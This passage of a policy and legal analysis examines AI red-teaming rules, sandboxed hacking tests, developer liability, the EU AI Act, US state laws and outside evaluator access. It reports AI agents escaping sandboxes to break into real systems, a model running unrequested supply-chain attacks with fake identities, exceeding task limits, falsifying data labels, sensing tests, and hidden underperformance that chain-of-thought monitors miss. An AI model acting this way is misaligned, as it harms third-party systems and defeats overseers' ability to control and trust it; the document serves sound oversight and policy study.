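Developers set safeguards according to what a model can do, and they can't learn this from a test in which the safeguards stop the model from trying. For example, OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and from then on it monitored every use of the model with tools. Without evidence of those abilities, it would have had less reason to impose this stricter monitoring.

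Anthropic's experience also supports more testing, though of a different kind. Its audits had missed the problem, so it added a hacking task deliberately misconfigured to have no permitted solution, to see what the model would do. A rule that every test must be solvable would forbid this task. Anthropic's conditions for outside partners are sensible as a default, but someone has to run tests that don't meet them.

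Opponents of limits also point out that attackers won't pause. OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of cooperating agents soon, and warns that their attacks will be more sophisticated than the one in July. Defenders need to know what such groups can do. This argument is strongest for models that attackers can already use, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and much weaker for an unreleased research model, which outsiders would have to steal. Delaying tests of that model by two weeks helps criminals very little, but a year's delay could leave defenders unprepared when another developer releases something similar.

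A restricted test can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer responds to the July break-ins by testing only with its customer instructions and classifiers on. The model would attempt far fewer break-ins, but its hacking ability would be the same. Someone who stole the weights could remove the classifiers and write new instructions. Shorter tests have a similar flaw, because a two-hour test would miss an attack that takes the model two days to find.

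Even sealed sandboxes make tests less realistic. Claude treated real companies as part of a simulation because its instructions said there was no internet. A model may behave differently when its targets appear simulated than when they appear real, so results from a sealed test don't necessarily predict how it will act online. AISI accepted the opposite risk and let Mythos 5 use the live internet. For such tests, the developer should at least get consent from the organisations whose systems the model is likely to contact, and block access to all other systems.

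### Alternatives to a ban

A lasting ban on testing models with reduced safeguards would prevent accidents like those in July, but it would also mean releasing models whose abilities nobody had measured. It would make sense only if developers also stopped training such models. A short pause is much easier to defend. Anthropic used its pause to build a classifier that detects and blocks escape attempts before the model can act, and OpenAI used its pause to rebuild the environments.

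Better sandboxes deal with the problem most directly. OpenAI now runs risky code inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network control, so a single flaw should no longer be enough for an agent to escape. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outside investigators don't expect security controls to be enough on their own as agents become more capable. An agent that can find one unknown flaw may find another, especially if hundreds of agents share what they learn.

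Monitoring can catch an escape that the sandbox fails to prevent. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its system detecting something suspicious. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A large developer can afford this, but it could be a serious burden for a university or a small evaluation firm.

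The duty to stop is probably more valuable than the faster alert. In several of the earlier failures summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), people had seen the warning and judged that work could continue. Under the new rule, uncertainty counts as a reason to stop. OpenAI is also building a mechanism that would end a run automatically if nobody responds, which would help at night and when staff are reluctant to interrupt an expensive experiment.

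Insurance would make sure that victims get paid. Insurers could also charge less for a well-sealed sandbox, which would reward care without a regulator having to write technical rules. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been only a few incidents, all recent and different. They may charge so much that small testers stop testing, or so little that the price doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Developers also have little need for insurance if the law doesn't make them pay for the damage.

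Prior approval would require a developer to justify a test or training run before starting it. The justification could be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. For a hacking test, the developer might have to show why the model can't leave the sandbox, who would notice if it did, and how quickly they could stop it.

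A developer needs to know how good the model is at hacking before it can argue that the sandbox will hold, but the test is meant to find that out. Testing in stages makes this problem manageable. The developer could begin with few agents, short time limits and close supervision, and use those results to justify the next stage. OpenAI took a similar approach in August, when it paused its largest training run to do smaller runs and evaluations first.

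Requiring an outside body to approve every test would slow testing considerably, and most red-teaming, such as asking a chatbot for dangerous instructions, carries no risk of accidentally breaking into a stranger's server. Approval seems justified for a narrow group of tests, in which a very capable model runs without cyber safeguards and can execute code for hours or days. For these, a developer should have to show that it has independent layers of containment and a person responsible for stopping the run. The July incident makes it hard to argue that developers alone can judge whether their precautions are good enough.

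### Is the developer liable for its agent?

A charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intent. According to Stanciuc, legal experts told Bloomberg that intent is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack test targets, and nothing in either report suggests that anyone wanted them to attack Hugging Face. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, thinks an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody would be legally responsible.

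Prosecutors would have a better case if staff knew that an agent was inside someone else's system and let it continue. The public record doesn't show that this happened at OpenAI. The alert that staff dismissed in June concerned activity inside the company's own network. A team had seen unauthorised internet access in May, but that is better evidence of carelessness than of intent to break into anyone's computer.

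In a civil lawsuit for negligence, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and caused damage, but not that it meant any harm. Hugging Face could point to the ignored warnings and to the decision to restart testing on 7 July. OpenAI could answer that the agents used flaws that even the maker of the package software didn't know about. In a suit over Anthropic's breaches, a court would have to divide the blame between Irregular, which supplied the environment, and Anthropic, which supplied the model and the instructions.

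The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. That policy depends on victims winning in court, and the experts quoted by Bloomberg doubt they can.

Two proposals in Congress would make it easier to hold developers liable. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to place reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft that would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. If agents escaped from a well-built sandbox through a flaw that nobody could have known about, the developer could argue under the Senate bill that its precautions were reasonable, but it would have to pay for any harm under Trahan's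 draft.

Trahan's approach is fairer to victims, who had no say in the test and can't inspect the sandbox. It also gives the developer a reason to consider whether each additional run is worth the risk. But the developer would pay for accidents while the public gets much of the benefit from flaws found before release, so developers might skip some useful tests. The Senate bill should make clear that a secure sandbox can count as a reasonable limit, because testers who switch off a model's classifiers are deliberately removing limits on its hacking abilities.

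### From threats to incentives for reporting

Regulators and victims often learn about these incidents only if the developer tells them. Anthropic identified its three breaches on 24 July, informed the organisations it could reach on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. If it had kept quiet, two of the victims might never have known about the breaches.

On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had set up in late September, told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrective action. UA.News notes that the published account of the demand included no sanctions and no way to check compliance. A company deciding whether to report an incident therefore did not know what would happen to it afterwards.

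The administration changed its approach in November. Shorouk News, an Egyptian newspaper, relays a Bloomberg report that task force officials recommended at a closed White House meeting that government agencies ease their liability policies for cybersecurity incidents. An unnamed official said the agencies should limit liability for 12 months, possibly longer. The officials thought the standards that agencies had used to take action after cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

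Agencies still have to act on this recommendation. As reported, it concerns what federal agencies do, so it may not stop Hugging Face from suing OpenAI or a state from bringing charges. It is also unclear how the recommendation fits with the work of the Justice Department, which announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the task force will coordinate AI cases across the department and develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct. If that guidance doesn't mention voluntary reports, lawyers may still advise companies to say as little as possible.

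Limited relief for companies that report break-ins is a good idea because, like a safe harbour for outside researchers, it encourages people to disclose what they would otherwise have an incentive to hide. But a researcher would have to avoid harm and report promptly to keep that protection, and a developer should have to meet similar conditions. An agency could agree not to penalise a company on the basis of its own prompt report, but still act if the company had ignored earlier warnings or restarted a test too soon. Victims should also keep their right to claim compensation, because reporting a break-in doesn't repair the damage.

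## Laws that require testing in the European Union and US states

Without a legal duty to test its model, a company can avoid finding flaws it would have to report. The European Union imposes this duty on developers of the most capable models. US states have mostly chosen a weaker rule that requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks.

### The duty in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause widespread harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

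Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Under the Act, the purpose of adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, is to identify and reduce systemic risks. The article also requires developers to report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

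Article 55 doesn't set a minimum number of test attempts or give outsiders a right to take part in testing. It also contains no defence for a tester who breaks another law, so a developer testing whether its image generator can produce CSAM can't rely on Article 55 as a defence if a test produces an illegal image.

### Research and testing before release

The *EU AI Act* (2024) excludes from its scope "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. A recital explains that the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research. Developers can therefore experiment on an unfinished model without first meeting the Act's requirements, although other EU laws still apply.

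A company that plans to sell a model in Europe can't use this exclusion to put off all its testing until after the launch. The exclusion seems to conflict with a duty to test, since the most useful time to find a flaw is before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, separates two easily confused questions: whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally, and what a developer must do before releasing a model that the Act does cover.

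Whether the Act covers internal use is unsettled. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so a company whose Paris office uses an unreleased system to write software may already have duties under the Act. Pistillo suggests that internal use generally counts, unless the company developed and used the system solely for scientific research. A company that used the system only in San Francisco would have a better argument that the Act doesn't apply, though another clause covers systems whose output is used in the EU.

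The exclusion would probably have covered OpenAI's July tests of the research model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the model. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Agents that escape from a sandbox don't fit that definition well. The EU's main AI law may therefore have little effect on the kind of test that did the most damage in 2026.

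### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

Article 55 leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers must show that they comply with the Act, either by relying on the Code or by other adequate means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list.

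That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires "open-ended testing" to look for unexpected behaviour. Its examples of suitable methods include red-teaming, benchmarks and "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which could help companies that are not allowed to handle nuclear secrets. Signatories must also test their safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaking. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve, so asking a few dangerous questions and recording the refusals does not meet the standard.

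Before release, signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if it shows, using benchmark scores and a comparison of the two models' safeguards, that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. It can also go ahead if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable for a rare speciality, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

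After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market;
- its chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, if these are available;
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, if one exists.

Few independent researchers could get the unguarded version by opening an account. The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, but it can give fewer people access to the unguarded version than to the public one. The exception for similarly safe models also applies here.

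The Code also contains a protection similar to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators over their testing or publications. "Technical" retaliation would presumably include closing an account. To keep this protection, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks). The usual period in software security is 90 days.

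This is the strongest protection that the largest developers have promised to outside testers, but it appears to cover only evaluators the company has accepted. A student who jailbreaks Claude through her own account without applying can't safely rely on it. The Code also concerns systemic risks, so an evaluator studying a narrow fault, such as a chatbot's wrong advice about one city's parking rules, would have trouble being accepted.

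The Code does not explain how an evaluator could get compensation for retaliation. She could complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but independent review of suspensions would help her more.

### The Commission's power to test models itself

The Commission doesn't have to rely on the developer's results. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to demand information as the foundation of enforcement, backed by fines for incomplete or misleading answers. If the information isn't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows it to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. Developers that refuse access can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,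 whichever is higher.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, gives the European Commission better access than almost any outside red-teamer has had. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, which can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Developers must remove technical constraints that would seriously impede the evaluation, which could include rate limits or classifiers.

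The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This keeps the developer from learning the test questions and training its next model to pass them. But it also removes a record that could help investigators if an evaluator's test caused an accident, so the Commission would need to keep a secure log itself.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months, though such contracts don't automatically disqualify them. This is a sensible precaution, but many experienced evaluators have worked for developers because that was the only way to get deep access to their systems.

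In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs evidence of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act. By contrast, the US government's June letter to Anthropic gave no reason for its restrictions. A single jailbreak would not obviously meet the European test, because the Act requires developers to look for and reduce risks, not to build a model that nobody can break. A developer that tests thoroughly should therefore be less likely to face action from the Commission than one with no test results.

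artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the power to evaluate took effect. For the first year of the duty to test, the Commission therefore could not use this power to check whether a developer's adversarial testing was any good.

### State laws in the United States

State legislators moved towards transparency requirements after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter safety bill, in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the later bills focused less on liability and more on making large developers publish their safety protocols. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the modest proposals that became law largely match what companies were already doing.

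California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, and to report the results of their assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also assess risks from their internal use of frontier models, which the EU Act doesn't expressly mention. But developers decide which tests to run. They must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, and could comply by reporting that none were.

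The table compares the main state measures, including two California bills from 2025 that would regulate the people who check AI systems.

| Measure | Status | Does it require testing? | Does it admit outsiders? | Does it protect outside testers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Risk assessment, by methods the developer chooses | No, but the developer must disclose their role | No |
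| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Risk assessment under a published framework | No general right of access | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Risk assessment under a published framework | Auditors, every year from 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 | Bill introduced in 2025 | Standards set by private certifying bodies | The certifying bodies | No; its early text protected certified developers |
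| California AB 1405 | Bill introduced in 2025 | No | Would create a state register of AI auditors | No |

Illinois's law will give outsiders a stronger role than the other two enacted laws. However, an auditor might confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without looking for jailbreaks that the company missed.

A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require an independent evaluation of each category of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days, which is much closer to compulsory outside testing. The frequency would suit products that change several times a year, but it might use up the small supply of qualified evaluators on repeated checks of the same model.

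All of these duties concern extreme harm, so a developer could comply fully without testing for racial bias. In California, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident, or more than $1 billion in damage.

### A review finds no safe harbour

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, a review from disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten measures in seven states as of 24 August 2026, four of them already law. It found that the measures do not regulate researchers or make them liable, but also provide no safe harbour for good-faith security research done with the help of an AI model. Such research differs slightly from red-teaming the model itself. For instance, a researcher might use Claude to look for security flaws in a bank's website with the bank's permission.

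SB 53 fits this finding because it doesn't stop a company from closing the account of an outsider who reports a critical safety incident to the state. It does let members of the public make such reports, and it protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious dangers. States can protect testers, as Arkansas did in its 2025 law on abuse images, which exempts good-faith AI safety evaluations. That law wasn't among the frontier-AI measures in the review.

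disclose.io's review argues that these laws could make research harder indirectly. A state requires a developer to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, so the developer tracks its model's hacking abilities and adds filters, which also block testers who have permission. The review concedes that the last step is an inference, because no statute orders such a filter and developers already had them. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, for example, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its first attempts at forensic analysis. Its staff had to use an open-weight model on their own computers.

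Connecticut's new law partly avoids the problem by defining a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system, which excludes authorised tests. But the definition only affects which dangers the developer must plan for, and the developer can still suspend the tester. The review suggests that other states copy the definition and add a sentence saying that the law doesn't require developers to restrict authorised research. That would give a company's lawyers a reason to approve such research, with almost no harm to public safety.

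The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, could replace much of this state law. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing new substantive duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. It contains no protection for security research. As of late August, neither of the House committees responsible for it had scheduled a hearing.

### The incentive not to look

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, a process called discovery. If someone sues an AI company over harm that its model caused, their lawyers can ask for test logs, internal messages and draft reports. A red team that made a million attempts may have recorded thousands of failures, and the lawyers need only a few that resemble what happened to their client.

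Records like these can turn an ordinary claim of carelessness into a claim that the company knew about the danger and ignored it. Ford's crash tests had this effect in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a case about a Pinto fire, because they had shown that the car's fuel system was vulnerable in rear collisions. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment in addition to compensating the victim.

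A simple calculation shows when a company would save money by not testing. Suppose that a flaw will lead to a successful lawsuit unless the company fixes it. The company pays D if it didn't know about the flaw and D + K if its records prove that it did. Let f be the chance that it can fix a flaw it finds. Ignoring the cost of the tests and repairs, it expects to pay D without testing and (1 − f)(D + K) with testing. Testing is cheaper only if

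f > K / (D + K).

If D is $10 million and K is $30 million, testing lowers the company's expected bill only if it can fix more than 75% of the flaws it finds. If it can fix only half, testing doubles the expected bill from $10 million to $20 million. The incentive to test is therefore weakest for flaws with no known fix, which include many jailbreaks.

The calculation leaves out several reasons to test. If a test finds a flaw that a company can't fix, the company can still withhold the model or restrict who uses it. Courts may also find that a careful developer would have tested, so ignorance is often a poor defence. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish failures that their own tests found, which suggests that fear of lawsuits doesn't always stop companies from testing. Outsiders can't easily tell how often it does, because companies have little reason to record why they decided against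 a test.

### Can lawyers keep the results secret?

Companies sometimes ask their lawyers to commission a sensitive investigation in the hope that attorney-client privilege will keep it out of court. The privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that it does not protect the underlying facts. If a company tested a model with questions about nerve agents, its lawyer could keep her memo about the test confidential, but the other side could still ask an engineer under oath what the model answered.

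A related rule protects documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. It is hard to argue that this rule covers routine red-teaming before a release. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had commissioned it. The court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons even without a lawsuit. A legal duty to test strengthens this argument against AI developers, because they have to do the tests whether or not they expect a lawsuit.

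Trying to preserve privilege can also make tests less useful. Sharing results widely risks losing the privilege, so lawyers may withhold them from the engineers who need to fix the model. They may also ask for an oral briefing instead of a written report, which leaves the next team without a record to check. Such secrecy could also conflict with the Code, since signatories must describe their results to the AI Office. The AI Act requires the authorities to keep this information confidential, but that doesn't make the developer's own copy privileged in an American court.

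The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lending law, is a better model. A lender that tests itself for discrimination can keep the results out of a lawsuit if it takes appropriate corrective action, but it can't hide the fact that it ran the test. A similar law for AI could reward companies that look for flaws and act on what they find. If a flaw has no known fix, the law could accept closer monitoring or withdrawing the affected feature as corrective action.

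Such a privilege would also take evidence away from people the model has harmed. A narrower rule would let victims use the test results to show what went wrong, but stop them from using a timely, good-faith test to claim punitive damages. In the calculation above, this would reduce K and leave D unchanged. That seems fairer than full secrecy, provided that a company loses the protection if it finds a serious flaw and does nothing.

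### Does a duty to test solve the problem?

A duty to test makes ignorance more expensive. If a company that skipped its tests has to pay an additional penalty N, testing becomes cheaper when

f > (K − N) / (D + K).

With N at $20 million and the other figures unchanged, the company needs to be able to fix only 25% of the flaws it finds, down from 75%. But this holds only if the authorities can tell a real test from a token one. A company worried about lawsuits could run an old list of harmful prompts, record a perfect score and avoid hiring an expert who might find something new. It would formally comply while creating very few damaging records.

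SB 53 is particularly likely to encourage vague promises because developers write their own frameworks. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each failure to follow its framework, so a specific promise, such as six weeks of attacks by outside experts, creates a legal risk that a vague one avoids. The annual audits in Illinois won't solve the problem if auditors only check whether the company kept its promises.

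The European Code is harder to satisfy with weak tests because signatories must match the elicitation skills of likely attackers and normally have to admit outside evaluators. They must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples have only about a 5% chance of including a failure that occurs in 1% of attempts, so they help little in finding flaws. But the AI Office can use them to judge whether the questions were serious, and it can ask for many more.

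The Commission's own evaluations should discourage shallow testing most, because a company that reports no failures risks having an independent team find one within days. This will only work if the Commission evaluates models often enough that developers expect it. Regulators in Europe and the US could also require companies that report a perfect score to publish the number of attempts it is based on.

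## Outside evaluators admitted by agreement

Signatories of the European Code must look for outside evaluators before a release, but they choose whom to admit. Elsewhere, access to a model that is unreleased or has no safeguards usually depends on a private agreement with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes these agreements as custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The terms that do become public appear mainly in evaluators' reports and in system cards, the documents on testing and safety that developers publish with new models.

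### What an agreement settles

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the access that several evaluators had to Astra before its release on 3 September.

| Evaluator | Subject | Version and safeguards | Time and other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Unauthorised attacks, sabotage and the ability to evade monitoring | Pre-release version | "Limited" time; raw chain of thought |
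| Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version | Three days, two of them with visible chain of thought |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Biological knowledge and tasks | Pre-release and helpful-only versions with classifiers off, plus two safeguarded versions | Length not disclosed |
| Irregular | Hacking | Pre-release version | Sandbox without public internet access |

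Apollo had only three days, even less than the week that evaluators of two Claude models had in 2025, but it could run many tests. In a simulated research project, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing any falsification.

In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. Without those two days of visible reasoning, Apollo would have had much less reason to doubt the reassuring result.

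The choice of safeguards matters just as much. On a 60-question OpenAI biology test, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal counts as correct. A helpful-only version narrows that range because it refuses less often.

Governments also test models by agreement. AISI lists voluntary collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In late 2024, AISI and the predecessor of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. CAISI has its own agreement with Anthropic, which has promised to keep staff available during government tests. Those staff can fix technical problems quickly, but they may also learn which questions the government asks.

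Investigators who arrive after an incident have to negotiate for records as well as time. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face attack but spent six days there over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators pointed out gaps.

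An agreement may also define what testers should look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and finds that their instructions differ widely, for instance in length, how specifically they name a risk, and what testers may do. It argues that instructions limit which harms testers can find, and that nobody can interpret results published without them. The same applies to automated red-teaming, because a person still writes the instructions.

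### Who controls publication?

Evaluators' contracts can bar them from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to Reuters, whose journalists saw one such contract. Technology companies often use clauses like this. But to judge the risk, readers may need information that an AI company considers a trade secret, such as how it trained a model that misbehaved.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

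Anthropic says that returning evaluators control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. For new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI says it does not seek approval over the full text. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

Anthropic's approval right is harder to defend than OpenAI's redactions. Readers who know that a report was redacted can trust it less, but they may never learn about a report that Anthropic refused to approve. Redactions could still hide the main finding, so it would help if a neutral reviewer read the full text and confirmed that the public version was not misleading.

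Developers can influence a report even when they have no right to approve it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They say that, apart from the redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledge that some of their decisions were influenced by a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

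### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's work on Astra illustrates what deeper access can reveal. Models had recently attacked real open-source projects, including in one of AISI's own tests in July, so AISI built a simulation to see whether Astra would do the same. It gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the result of every command, so Astra could not reach real systems.

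In some runs, without being asked, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software the target relies on. It wrote malicious code for projects outside the challenge and created fake identities to deceive their developers. It made legitimate contributions first to build trust.

The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that AISI tested the model with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card, published 25 days before AISI's own report, gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs (12%). The two figures may reflect different versions of the test or different ways of counting an attack, so combining them would be a mistake.

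When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, only 2 of 500 runs led to this behaviour, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.3%. A report that gave the result for only one version of the instructions would have badly misled anyone who didn't know the instructions.

OpenAI's own tests had given the opposite result. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well be safer than Sol for ordinary programming but more dangerous when a hacking task seems impossible. The simulation could easily have missed this danger because it drew on tasks that OpenAI employees had already given to earlier models.

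A tester with a public account could not have found most of what AISI found. Outsiders could not buy access before the release, and afterwards the classifiers would probably have stopped many of the runs. The tester would then have learned that the classifiers worked, but not how Astra behaves without them.

AISI could also read the raw chain of thought. In a subset of runs that were more likely to go wrong, Astra considered the limits of its task every time but often still exceeded them. It often asked for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), in some cases after recognising that they were automated. Someone who saw only the commands could have thought Astra had misunderstood the rules. Reasoning summaries would not have been a reliable substitute, because up to 80% were missing in AISI's long simulated hacking runs.

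AISI also measured what Astra can do without writing down any reasoning, a setting that OpenAI has no plans to offer to the public. Astra's "time horizon" in mathematics was 30.9 minutes, meaning that it could solve problems that would take a person that long about half the time. The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra's score may be too high if similar problems were in the training data. If the score is roughly right, Astra can do much more than GPT-5.6 Sol without leaving any reasoning for a monitor to read.

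The main reason to doubt the attack test is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. That possibility is only partly reassuring, because Claude had treated real companies as simulated ones in Anthropic's tests. AISI was running further experiments on how Astra's suspicion affected the result.

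### How much a result proves

An evaluator needs to know how strongly a result should change anyone's mind about a model. Kaur calculates this by comparing two possibilities, an unsafe model and a safer one. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial produces a harmful output if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the chance if it is safe. After n independent trials with no harmful output, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

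[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

The table applies Kaur's method to 520 prompts, assuming the safer model fails half as often as the unsafe one. A factor below 1 points toward the safer model.

| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Factor after no failures | Factor after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

Kaur rejects the view that benchmarks are close to worthless, because a clean result is strong evidence of safety when the failures being tested for are common. It is almost no evidence when they are rare. Even 100,000 clean trials can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe if an unsafe model would fail less than about 0.0014% of the time. For rare failures, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks.

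Kaur also correctly calculates that a clean result outweighs a single failure when the failure rate is above about 0.13%, but this doesn't mean that a clean result can cancel out a warning sign. At a rate of 1%, even one failure points toward the safer model, because the unsafe one would have failed about five times.

The formula also shows why a good test needs a comparison with other models. If a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, its failure to break a particular model is no evidence about whether that model is safe. AISI's test separates models much better. Suppose a new model behaves either like Astra, attacking in 29.2% of runs, or like GPT-5.6 Sol, attacking in 6.3%. Ten clean runs would reduce the odds that it resembles Astra by a factor of about 16, slightly more than the reduction from 520 clean prompts in the top row of the table. Evaluators therefore need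 good access to older models too. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of the older GPT-5.5.

More trials don't help if the test differs too much from real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results are informative outside the specific settings tested.

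### What tests of behaviour cannot settle

Evaluators can't verify some claims about a model by watching its behaviour, however many trials they run. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, give the example of a hidden objective. A model that conceals one throughout a test produces the same test record as a model without one. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for assessing bias or showing that a model has a particular ability, but object to relying on them for claims that something dangerous is absent.

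OpenAI's tests of Astra support this argument. OpenAI told the model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such covert underperformance reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment provides little evidence about whether it would do this by itself.

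Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to collect evidence from inside the model as well, which requires white-box access. They propose three methods:

- linear probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of a property such as deception in the model's activations;
- activation patching, in which a researcher replaces some of the activations to see whether the output changes;
- comparisons of the model's internals before and after training.

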